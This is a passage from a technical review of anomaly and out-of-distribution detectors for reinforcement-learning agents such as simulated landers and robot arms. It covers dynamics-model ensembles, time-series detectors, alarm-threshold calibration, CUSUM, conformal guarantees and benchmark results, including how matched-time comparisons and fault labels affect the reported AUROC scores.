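Every reading is between 2 and 4 metres per second, so a score based on single states stays in its normal range. A prediction based on the last reading and the engine setting is wrong by 2 metres per second from the moment the delay begins, because the readings rise when the engine should be slowing the craft and fall when the engine should be speeding it up.

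The evidence depends on the engine switching on and off. If the engine stayed off, the delayed readings would still rise by 1 at each step, and after the initial jump they would match the predictions. This may partly explain why even the best detector for delayed readings in Mittag and colleagues' tests, which predicts transitions, reached an AUROC of only 0.70. They added the delay to a recording after the flight, so the policy never acted on the delayed readings. If readings were delayed during a real flight, the policy would respond to old information, and its mistakes might eventually bring the craft into states that look unusual by themselves.

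Designers can sometimes fix the problem by changing the input without changing the formula. For example, giving a nearest-neighbour detector whole transitions turns it into a crude model of cause and effect. When Haider and colleagues did this for the pole-balancing cart, the AUROC for severe disturbances rose from 0.49 to 0.65.

### Predicting the next state

The physics in the delayed-reading example was known exactly, but designers of most agents have to learn a dynamics model from data. One such model, Haider and colleagues' *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), uses several networks that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one.

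They fit five networks to 90% of the data from 50 episodes of the trained policy. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own *bootstrap* sample, which they draw from the data with replacement, so that some transitions appear several times and others not at all. For each state variable, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next value. Training minimises

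$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the logarithmic term in the loss. The network therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a large variance where outcomes vary and a small one where they don't.

Once the agent is deployed, each network draws 200 possible next states from its predicted range at every step, for 1,000 in all. PEDM compares each of them with the state that follows and keeps only the smallest error:

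$$\min_{b,k} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( \hat{s}^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i} \right)^2$$

Here *b* is the network, *k* the draw and *M* the number of state variables. With the minimum, a transition counts as normal if at least one prediction is close. Suppose gusts of wind make the lander's next falling speed uncertain, and the draws are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. If the true speed is 2.4, the smallest squared error is 0.01, while the average is 0.74. If the true speed is 4.0, the smallest is 2.25, because gusts in the predicted range would not produce that speed. The minimum separated normal from disturbed transitions better than the mean, median or maximum in all the reported tests.

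Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum has a weakness, because with enough draws, one will eventually land close to any outcome, however strange. They didn't see this with 200 draws per network, but a model that predicts a very wide range of outcomes could hide an anomaly in the same way.

A more obvious score is the probability density that the networks assign to the observed next state. It worked about as well as the smallest error on the pole-balancing cart, which has five state variables, but worse on a simulated running robot with 23, where its AUROC was 0.84 against 0.93. In many dimensions, small errors in each variable combine into a very low density, even for a normal transition.

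PEDM looks one step ahead, which limits its response to slow faults. If a sensor drifts by 0.01 at every step and ordinary errors are about 0.05, no single step stands out. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, had earlier built a detector that can predict further ahead. Their networks have a memory of past observations and feed each prediction back in as the input for the next. To score step *t*, the detector uses observations up to step *t* − Δ, and averages the absolute errors of *M* sampled predictions from each of *e* networks:

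$$A_t = \frac{1}{M e} \sum_{i} \left| o_t - \hat{o}^{(i)}_t \right|$$

The tests used five networks and eight samples from each. At Δ = 20 steps ahead, the drifting sensor's reading is 0.2 away from the value predicted from earlier readings, four times the ordinary error. A longer horizon helped with sensor drift in the tests, but the average results across all anomaly types were similar at 1, 10 and 20 steps. A prediction 20 steps ahead also accumulates its own errors, and it can't be compared with the actual reading until those 20 steps have passed.

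Their detector also doesn't receive the agent's actions as input. It has to learn from past observations both what the policy usually does and how the environment responds, so its score may rise when either changes.

### What a large prediction error means

A prediction error mixes several causes. Suppose that in the reference data a state and action lead on average to a next value *f*, and that a change in the environment shifts this average by δ. The outcome also varies randomly with variance σ², and the model's prediction differs from *f* by an error *b*, which is *f* minus the prediction. The expected squared error is then

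$$\sigma^2 + (\delta + b)^2$$

The falling speed could have an expected squared error of 0.04 because gravity has changed enough to add 0.2 metres per second (δ = 0.2), because the air is as turbulent as it always was, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, or because the model was never accurate in this region (*b* = 0.2). Only the first is a change in the world. A change can also hide a flaw in the model. If δ is 0.2 and *b* is −0.2, they cancel and the prediction looks perfect.

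The three causes call for different responses. More reference data would improve a poor model but would not make turbulent air less random. If gravity has changed, even a large amount of old data is a poor guide.

Randomness and ignorance can also be hard to separate. Sedlmeier and colleagues give the example of predicting how far cars travel on a highway in a given time. Without speed measurements, the distances vary in a way that more data of the same kind can't explain. When the data include speed but all the cars so far have driven equally fast, predictions for a faster car are uncertain, but observing faster cars will reduce that uncertainty. Apparent randomness may therefore come from a missing measurement. Adding a wind gauge to the lander could let the model predict much of the variation now included in σ².

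### Disagreement between models

Training several models can reveal some of the model's ignorance. If *B* models predict different next states, the data probably didn't settle the answer. The disagreement score is the spread of their predictions around their average:

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left\| \hat{s}^{(b)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

If the models predict only averages, turbulence adds little to this score once they have enough data, because they all converge on the same average. The score is also available before the agent acts, so the lander could reject an engine burst if the models' predictions of its effects differ widely. It can measure its prediction error only after firing the engine.

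But the formula doesn't include the next state the agent actually observes. Suppose gravity doubles while the lander is in a familiar state. The models receive the same inputs as before, so their predictions agree as closely as before, even though they are now all wrong. Disagreement can rise only later, if the stronger gravity pulls the lander into states that the models have little data on.

The models can also make the same mistake. They usually have the same design and learn from overlapping data, so they may all extend a trend beyond the data in the same wrong direction. Haider and colleagues tested a score based on the variance of all 1,000 predicted states, which combines disagreement between the networks with the randomness that each one predicts. Its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.74 across four simulated robots, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the score based on the smallest error.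 They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes. The variance score probably also does worse because it ignores the observed outcome, and many of their disturbances changed forces or masses without immediately changing the state.

Using both scores narrows down the cause. A large error with strong disagreement between the networks suggests that the model lacks data. If the networks disagree little and the error is well outside the range of randomness they predict, this suggests that the environment has changed, but a mistake common to all the networks would look the same. Telling these two causes apart requires outside evidence, such as a test of the same manoeuvre under conditions known to be normal.

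### Uncertainty in the agent's value estimates

An earlier approach used the agent's own network. Many agents learn a *value function* *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the discounted return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues gave the agent's network ten separate outputs, or *heads*, on top of shared layers. In one version, each head learned from a random 70% of the data. The anomaly score was the variance of the ten estimates for the agent's action. Another version added the output of a fixed random network to each head, to make the heads differ more where they had no data.

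Another method, *dropout*, randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much its estimate varies from run to run. In the lander with a moved landing pad, the version with fixed random networks reached an F1 score of 0.90, while dropout scored between 0.28 and 0.48. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected, and 1 is perfect. In a simpler grid world, dropout's uncertainty fell sharply between two layouts even though the agent's return was also falling.

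The test favoured the method because the researchers had added the pad's coordinates to the state, so the network received the change directly as an unfamiliar input. Like disagreement between dynamics models, the score contains no information about an action's outcome, so it would not reflect an engine failure until the craft's state became unusual.

Haider and colleagues left the method out of their later comparison because it works only for agents that choose from a list of actions, and their robots had continuous controls. Their own variance score performed poorly, which is evidence against relying on variance alone. But this is only indirect evidence about value estimates, because ten value heads can disagree where dynamics models agree.

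### Patterns over several steps

Some faults change neither the individual states nor the single transitions very much. Nasvytis and colleagues studied noise that becomes correlated over time, as when dirt on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way. They generate it with

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where ε is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the last error carries over. Compare two invented series of instrument errors:

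- +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1
- +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1

Both series contain the same eight values, which average zero, but their *autocorrelation* differs. Multiplying each error by the next one, adding the products and dividing by the sum of the squared errors gives 0.125 for the first series and 0.625 for the second. A detector that scores one reading at a time cannot distinguish them. PEDM performed close to chance in most of these tests, but much better on one kind of correlated noise in a robot arm's readings.

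The DEXTER detector processes windows of ten consecutive states. It treats each state variable as a separate series and calculates hundreds of statistics for each window, including the minimum, median, number of peaks and autocorrelation. It then fits an *isolation forest* to each variable's statistics.

An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone. With the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, a random cut between 1 and 20 has an 84% chance of falling above 4 and isolating the 20 at once. The value 3 always needs at least two cuts. The forest repeats this over many random trees and averages the number of cuts, *h*(*x*). The standard score is

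$$2^{-h(x)/c(n)}$$

where *c*(*n*) is the average number of cuts for a sample of *n* points. Points that are easy to isolate score close to 1. DEXTER averages the forests' scores over all the state variables.

The average can hide a fault in a single variable. If one of the lander's eight variables scores 0.9 and the others keep their normal score of 0.4, the overall score rises only from 0.4 to 0.46. Because each forest uses only one variable, DEXTER also can't detect the high, slow craft from the start of this section if its height and speed each follow an ordinary pattern. Nasvytis and colleagues list correlations across variables and the fixed window length as subjects for future work. DEXTER did worse than PEDM on most of the severe physics disturbances, which can show up in a single transition.

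A later detector keeps only two statistics. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, count 794 features per window in DEXTER and replace them with the window's mean and the similarity between its last reading and the earlier ones:

$$k = s \cdot \exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{w-1} (x_w - x_i)^2 \right)$$

Here *w* is the length of the window, and *s* and σ are settings that control the scale. They report that this needs about 600 times less computation and is on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong alternatives. The mean alone can reveal some correlated noise, because uncorrelated errors tend to cancel. In the second series above, the first four errors average +1. But shuffling the earlier readings within a window changes neither statistic, so some information about the order of events never reaches the isolation forest.

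### What each detector can register

A detector can respond to a fault it cannot observe directly if the fault changes the agent's state. When Mittag and colleagues made the lander's engine command stick, a kernel density estimate with no information about the engine had the highest AUROC. The stuck command soon moved the craft into unusual states. The researchers caution that this result does not mean the detector identified the fault. The table marks such cases "late" because the score rises only after the fault has moved the agent.

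The entries follow from each detector's formula and inputs, and assume the detector is well fitted. The first four detectors score single states. Ensemble disagreement uses the state and action, and PEDM also uses the next state.

| Detector | Unfamiliar state, normal physics | Ordinary values in an unusual combination | Changed physics, familiar states | Delayed readings | Noise correlated over time |
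|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes, if the usual relation is roughly linear | Late | No | No |
| Nearest neighbours, kernel density | Yes | Yes, with enough data | Late | No | No |
| Autoencoder | Usually | Usually | Late | No | No |
| Random network distillation | Usually | Usually | Late | No | No |
| PEDM | Only if it predicts badly there | Only if it predicts badly there | Yes | Yes, when actions vary | Rarely |
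| Ensemble disagreement | Usually | Usually | Late | Rarely | No |
| Value uncertainty | Usually | Usually | Late | Rarely | No |
| DEXTER | Yes, if single variables look unusual | No | If the pattern of motion changes | Mainly when the delay starts | Yes |

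## Setting the alarm threshold and testing detection

To turn an anomaly score into an alarm, designers must choose a threshold. They usually have no examples of the faults they worry about, so they base it on how high the score climbs when nothing is wrong.

### Calibrating on held-out flights

Designers usually set some normal flights aside, fit the detector on the rest, and score the held-out flights. They then put the threshold at a high percentile of these scores. With 1,000 held-out scores, the 99th percentile is roughly the 990th lowest, so ten normal scores lie above it.

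The flights have to be held out because a detector tends to score its own reference data too low. Nearest-neighbour detection is the extreme case, because every stored state is at distance zero from itself. A threshold calibrated on the stored states would therefore be zero, and practically every new state would raise an alarm. A neural network that has partly memorised its training data has a milder form of the same problem. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of a detector called ACTI, therefore used four separate sets of clean episodes for every policy, with 30 episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to record how scores normally change over an episode, 20 to set the threshold and 20 to test.

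In the OOD-RL-Bench tests, Mittag and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for nearly all the detectors. For PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state, they used the highest score on any held-out transition. This choice had a large effect on how soon PEDM raised an alarm.

### False alarms over a whole flight

A threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless steps would produce an average of five false alarms in a harmless flight of 500 steps, the maximum length. If the steps were independent, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of harmless flights of that length would have no false alarms.

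Suppose the designers will accept a false alarm in 1% of harmless flights. The rate per step, *p*, then has to satisfy

$$1 - (1 - p)^{500} = 0.01$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.00002, or one step in 50,000. Thirty reference flights contain at most 15,000 steps, so on average they would contain only 0.3 of the scores that the designers need to locate. Even a threshold that no clean step crosses doesn't settle the matter. Zero alarms in 15,000 independent steps is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/15,000, or 0.0002. At that rate almost 10% of harmless flights would still have an alarm. Ruling out anything above 0.00002 would take about 150,000 clean steps without an alarm, or 300 full flights.

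Real steps are not independent, and false alarms tend to come in runs. If they always came in runs of ten, an average of five alarming steps per flight would mean half a run per flight, and only about 39% of harmless flights would have any false alarms. Clustering therefore reduces how often an operator is interrupted, but it also makes the false-alarm rate harder to estimate, because 15,000 correlated scores contain less information than 15,000 independent ones.

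The tolerable false alarm rate depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a fault, and the detector catches every fault but also raises a false alarm in 1% of flights without one. In 1,000 flights, it will raise one real alarm and about ten false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

### Accumulating evidence

Designers can combine evidence from several steps to reduce false alarms without raising the threshold on single steps. The simplest way is to average the last few scores. Another is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Aljaafari and colleagues describe it as an application of sequential hypothesis testing, in which a statistician updates a likelihood ratio with each new observation and stops once the ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary.

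CUSUM keeps a running total *g* of how far the scores *e* exceed their normal average ν:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Subtracting the slack *k* at every step keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total *g*, which can never fall below zero. An alarm sounds when *g* passes its own threshold. In the following invented flight, the normal average is 10, the slack is 1, and a fault begins at step 6.

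| Step | Condition | Score | Average of last three | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 10 | | 0 |
| 2 | Normal | 14 | | 3 |
| 3 | Normal | 8 | 10.7 | 0 |
| 4 | Normal | 9 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 5 | Normal | 10 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 6 | Fault begins | 13 | 10.7 | 2 |
| 7 | Fault | 12 | 11.7 | 3 |
| 8 | Fault | 14 | 13.0 | 6 |
| 9 | Fault | 12 | 12.7 | 7 |
| 10 | Fault | 14 | 13.3 | 10 |

No threshold on single scores can separate the fault from the isolated 14 at step 2, which is as high as any score the fault produces. With a threshold of 12 for the average and 5 for CUSUM, neither method raises an alarm at step 2, and both raise one at step 8, after a delay of two steps.

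The two methods differ more on small shifts. If a fault raises the average score by 1.5, the three-step average will stay around 11.5 and cross 12 only by chance. CUSUM gains 0.5 per step on average, so it passes its threshold of 5 after about ten steps. CUSUM's delay is roughly the threshold divided by the amount by which the shift exceeds the slack. A shift smaller than the slack may never trigger an alarm.

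ACTI measured this trade-off at a middle level of fault severity. Averaging its score over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. CUSUM did badly in both test suites described below, with an average AUROC of 0.495 in OOD-RL-Bench. The method assumes that the average stays stable during normal operation, but a lander's height and speed change throughout an ordinary descent, so the sum probably grows whether or not anything has gone wrong.

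### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* replaces the informal percentile with one that has a proof behind it. Take *n* held-out normal scores and one new normal score. If the *n* + 1 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is as likely as any other, then the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from lowest to highest. The designers choose a false-alarm rate α and put the threshold at the score with rank

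$$\lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th. The new score exceeds it only if it ranks among the top five of 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The argument needs no bell curve or any other assumption about the shape of the data. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses conformal inference for this reason, to free a Mahalanobis detector from its Gaussian assumption.

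This guarantee limits false alarms on normal data but sets no minimum on how many anomalies the detector will catch. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it, raising an alarm on 5% of normal inputs and also on 5% of anomalies.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guarantee on the share of anomalies detected. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild the next state given the current one, so each transition yields five reconstruction errors. They set the threshold so that a share δ of the errors from clean flights fall below it. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ.

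If δ = 0.05, the guaranteed detection rate is 95%. The threshold is then so low that 95% of clean errors lie above it. Provided that anomalous transitions produce larger errors than clean ones, at least 95% of their errors will lie above it too. But with one network, 95% of clean transitions will also trigger alarms. With five networks, all five errors must exceed the threshold, so about 77% of clean transitions would trigger alarms if the errors were independent, and up to 95% if they rose and fell together. This requirement also lowers the detection rate that can be guaranteed. Setting δ = 0.95 gives a tolerable false-alarm rate of 5% or less, but reduces the guaranteed detection rate to 5%.

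Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. Their ensemble is meant to reduce the false-alarm rate, but they give no bound on it. Their detector ranked transitions well. In a lunar lander with altered physics or disturbed actions, its AUROC was 0.762, compared with 0.648 for PEDM. On a simulated four-legged robot, its AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.799 for PEDM. Since the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, these results can't confirm the guarantee.

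The ordinary guarantee can also fail in reinforcement learning because steps in the same flight are not exchangeable with steps from other flights. In the extreme case, every step of a flight has the same score, perhaps because each flight has its own level of wind. The designers' 15,000 calibration scores from thirty flights then have only thirty distinct values, and the 99th percentile is the highest of these. A new harmless flight exceeds that score with probability 1/31, and if it does, all 500 steps raise an alarm. The rate of false alarms per step is therefore 3.2%, although the designers asked for 1%.

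They can avoid this by calibrating on whole flights. If they record the highest score from each of 99 clean flights and use the largest of these as the threshold, a new harmless flight has at most a 1% chance of raising any alarm. This holds however the steps within a flight depend on each other, as long as the flights are exchangeable. The flights are no longer exchangeable if the policy changes or the craft moves to a windier site. With only thirty clean flights, the lowest false-alarm rate they can guarantee is 1/31, or 3.2% of flights.

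A threshold this high makes faults harder to detect, because the alarm sounds only when a score exceeds every score from 99 normal flights. Also, once the agent starts to slow down or hand over control after an alarm, it visits different states from those in the calibration data. The guarantee doesn't cover these states, and no calibration on past flights can fix that.

### The benchmarks of 2021

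Researchers create faults themselves because they need to know when a fault started to measure detection. Two groups published collections of such faults for reinforcement learning in 2021. In the larger one, according to Aljaafari and colleagues, Danesh and Fern introduced four sensor faults (random noise, a dead sensor, a miscalibrated sensor and a drifting sensor) and four changes to the physics (wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and an altered body).

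The other group changed physical parameters in two simple control tasks and corrupted the images in the video game *Pong* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For a cart that balances a pole, they varied gravity, masses, pole length and force from a tenth to ten times their normal values, which made 90 altered versions. They then ran the trained agent and tested detectors on the versions in which it failed. This tied the benchmark to the agent's unreliable behaviour, unlike most later benchmarks.

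Their headline figures are harder to use, because they give each method's AUROC on the version of the task where it did best. An ensemble reached 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. On the other control task, a swinging pendulum, the ensemble's best result was 0.619 and dropout's was 0.727. The highest of dozens of results is weak evidence of how a detector performs on a fault its designers didn't pick.

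### Eight detectors and nine faults

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in 2026, tests every detector on the same flights and reports an average for each fault. They fitted eight detectors to the thirty reference flights of the trained lander, then tested them on twenty flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

The researchers added five of the faults to recordings of completed flights. They introduced the other four during the flight and let the policy react, because those faults change how the craft moves. Adding them to a recording would have produced states that don't follow from the actions.

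For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and its average delay. A flight without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. The last column shows the share of clean steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The *time-series* detector summarises a moving window of readings with statistics such as their average and spread.

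| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) | Clean steps alarming at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random error in every reading | Time-series | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Correlation break | Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly replaced by zero | Time-series | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Regime switch | Readings shifted and more variable | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.6% |
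| Dynamics scaling | Each movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | 17.0% |
| Stuck engine | An old command repeated | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 50.9% |
| Gradual drift | Movements enlarged little by little | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | 48.7% |
| Observation delay | Old readings in place of new ones | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | 84.6% |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | 87.6% |

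PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, 0.874, followed by the time-series detector with 0.839 and kernel density with 0.730. But it was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 271.9 out of 334 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute this to its threshold, because many faulty transitions scored higher than clean ones from the same moment but still below the highest held-out clean score. For action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors but never raised an alarm.

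On the lander with enlarged movements, PEDM had a higher AUROC than the time-series detector (0.927 against 0.899) but took 297 steps to raise its alarm, compared with 27. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms, so the difference in delay reflects the calibration rule as well as the detectors.

Short detection delays can also be misleading. CUSUM had the shortest average delay on action-conditioned dynamics, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.470. It ranked faulty steps no higher than clean ones, so it was not responding to the fault, and its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after step 166.

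The low AUROC for action-conditioned dynamics may be due as much to the labels as to the detectors. The benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous, including those on which the main engine is off and the physics is normal. Suppose the engine fires on 30% of steps, and a detector recognises those perfectly but can't distinguish the rest from clean steps. Its AUROC will be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. If the policy fires the main engine about that often, PEDM's 0.636 is close to the best that a score for single transitions could achieve, though a detector that also used recent steps could do better.

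The results also depend on how severe the researchers made each fault. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 came from movements 2.2 times their normal size. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged the movements by only 15%, the AUROC was 0.608.

### Comparing scores from the same moment

Researchers have often tested detectors by comparing scores before and after a fault begins within a single episode. Aljaafari and colleagues, for example, label the steps before the anomaly as normal and those after it as anomalous. This works only if normal scores stay level over an episode.

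A detector whose score is just the step number is useless, but it can still get a perfect AUROC. In a six-step flight with a fault from step 4 onwards, the faulty steps score 4, 5 and 6 and the normal ones 1, 2 and 3. Every faulty step scores higher than every normal one, so the AUROC is 1. If the faulty steps are instead compared with steps 4, 5 and 6 of an identical flight without a fault, both sets have the same scores and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

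Mittag and colleagues call this second method *matched-time* comparison, and all the AUROCs in the table above use it. They pair each faulty flight with a clean one that starts from the same random seed, and compare scores from the same time steps. When the fault affects the craft's motion, the two flights diverge after onset, so the comparison also reflects the fault's later consequences.

The correction mattered most for a detector that estimates a *Lyapunov exponent*, a measure of how quickly trajectories that start close together separate. When anomalous steps were compared with earlier steps of the same flights, its average AUROC was 0.901, one of the highest in the benchmark. Under matched-time comparison this fell to 0.539, little better than chance. PEDM's AUROC fell less, from 0.935 to 0.874. To confirm the cause, the researchers labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous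 in flights with no fault. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.812 on these meaningless labels, because its score tends to rise late in any flight. Kernel density had the opposite bias, with an AUROC of 0.376 on the same labels, so a comparison within flights would make it look worse than it is.

A deployed detector has no matching anomaly-free run for comparison, so any drift in its score remains a problem for the alarm. If a lander's scores normally rise near the ground, a single threshold will be too strict there and too lax higher up. Designers can instead calibrate each time step separately. With ACTI, this shortened the average detection delay by 16 steps compared with one calibration for the whole episode. Per-step calibration relies on episodes following a similar schedule. A lander that hovers for 100 steps before descending would be compared with the wrong part of a normal flight.

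### Testing the ACTI detector

The same three researchers ran the ACTI study to test a new detector under stricter conditions. They used six simulated environments, including the lunar lander, three walking or running robots and a simplified version of *Breakout*, and trained ten policies in each. A result from only one policy, as in OOD-RL-Bench, could be a quirk of that policy.

ACTI uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state and the action to the current state. The raw score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to what happened:

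$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Some normal transitions, such as a foot striking the ground, are hard to predict in either direction. The researchers hoped that the subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty and leave a clearer signal of real anomalies. They then measured how many standard deviations *i* was from its normal average at that time step and averaged the result over the last 20 steps.

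ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. It also scored each transition about 127 times faster, which matters for an alarm that has to run inside a control loop.

But the backward model didn't explain the result. A version with the forward model alone and the same calibration and averaging had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also raised alarms about two steps sooner, and the ACTI study recommends it over ACTI. Averaging over 20 steps contributed far more, adding 0.040 to the AUROC at the middle severity, about the size of ACTI's overall lead over PEDM. PEDM scores single transitions, so averaging its scores might close much of the gap.

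The researchers also repeated the test on clean episodes, with part of each episode arbitrarily labelled "anomalous". Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, still separated that part from the rest. In an earlier pilot with one policy and comparisons within episodes, giving the models the agent's actions appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. The gain was only 0.010 with matched times and ten policies per environment.

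The average of 0.958 covers only four faults: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and a stuck actuator. To avoid favouring any detector, the researchers set each fault's severity by its measured effect on the data before running the detectors. They dropped combinations of fault and environment whose effect they couldn't control, which left 39 of 54. Only these four faults remained in all six environments. The rule is fair to the detectors, but it left the hardest faults out of the average. Delayed readings remained in just two environments, and ACTI's AUROC for them was about 0.68, no better than PEDM's in OOD-RL-Bench.

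The delays also need to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. ACTI took 11.1 steps on average to raise an alarm and PEDM took 12.5, far less than in OOD-RL-Bench, although the faults and environments were different too. With thresholds at the 95th percentile, about 5% of clean steps raised an alarm, or about 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode. Random alarms on 5% of steps would detect a fault after an average delay of only 19 steps. The detectors were faster than that, but the comparison makes their delays less impressive, and few operators would tolerate so many false alarms.

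### What injected faults cannot show

In both studies, each fault starts at a fixed step, usually at full strength. Even the gradual drift in OOD-RL-Bench reaches its maximum after 200 steps. Real machines can wear out over months, and by then the reference data may include some of the wear. Both studies also introduce one fault at a time, whereas a hard landing might damage a leg, a sensor and an engine together. The ACTI study lists compound faults, real sensor noise and hardware degradation among the things its simulations leave out.

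The near-perfect scores for noise and dropout come from faults added to recordings. They show that a detector can recognise bad data in a log, but not whether the alarm would come before the policy acted on that data.

When the list of faults is public, designers may also tune a detector to the nine known faults, knowingly or not, and its score will then overstate how well it would detect an unknown one. ACTI suggests testing on families of anomalies that designers haven't seen. This is a better test, but it still covers only faults that someone has imagined.

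In both studies, the labels record when a researcher changed something, with no regard to whether the change put the craft in danger.

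## Checking whether unusual means dangerous

To find out whether an anomaly score tracks danger, researchers have to record harm separately from novelty and then compare the two. Each situation then falls into one of four cases. Take a robot that has learned to solder circuit boards from human demonstrations:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The robot solders a joint as in the demonstrations | The hot tip passes close to a person's fingers, as it did in every demonstration |
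| **Unusual** | Stray screws lie on the workbench | The robot drops the soldering iron |

The screws and the dropped iron are examples from *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026). The fingers are an invented example in which the person who recorded the demonstrations always steadied the board by hand.

A detector that measures only deviation will raise a false alarm over the screws and no alarm over the fingers. Making it more accurate doesn't help, because it is right that the screws are unusual and the fingers are not. Even a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unusual episode and no familiar one, would have these error rates, where *N* is the number of episodes of each kind:

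$$\text{false alarms per harmless episode} = \frac{N_{\text{unusual, harmless}}}{N_{\text{unusual, harmless}} + N_{\text{familiar, harmless}}}$$

$$\text{misses per dangerous episode} = \frac{N_{\text{familiar, dangerous}}}{N_{\text{familiar, dangerous}} + N_{\text{unusual, dangerous}}}$$

### A robot arm and five changes

*Can you trust your Agent?* reports an experiment that measured harm directly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target. After three million training steps, the arm succeeded about 99% of the time. They then froze the policy and ran it for 100 episodes in the original simulator and 100 under each of five changes. An episode counted as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

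| Condition | What changed | Successes | Episodes with a dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 99 | 0 |
| Big box | Twice the size in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Heavy box | Twenty times the weight | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere | A sphere in place of the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box position | Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 |
| Moving box | Box moves at 0.25 metres per second | 44 | 68 |

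Task success was not a reliable measure of safety. With the heavy box, successes and drops add up to 112 across 100 episodes, so the arm dropped the box and still delivered it in at least 12 of them. With the big box, the arm failed 86 times but had only 52 dangerous drops, so at least 34 failures involved no dangerous drop.

All 198 dangerous drops happened in changed environments, which supports using novelty as a warning. But 302 of the 500 episodes in changed environments had no dangerous drop. A perfect novelty detector would therefore catch every dangerous drop but also raise a false alarm in 302 of the 402 harmless episodes, or 75%.

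The researchers tested three real detectors, each fitted to another 100 episodes from the original simulator: a nearest-neighbour detector for single states, an *LSTM* (a network with a memory of earlier steps) that predicted several states ahead, and PEDM. They performed almost equally well on the usual test of telling changed episodes from unchanged ones, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

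### The last useful moment

An alarm can prevent a drop only if it comes early enough for something to be done. The researchers call the time between the alarm and the harmful event the *buffer time*. If the alarm comes at step *t*<sub>d</sub> and the box falls at step *t*<sub>c</sub>, the buffer is

$$t_b = t_c - t_d$$

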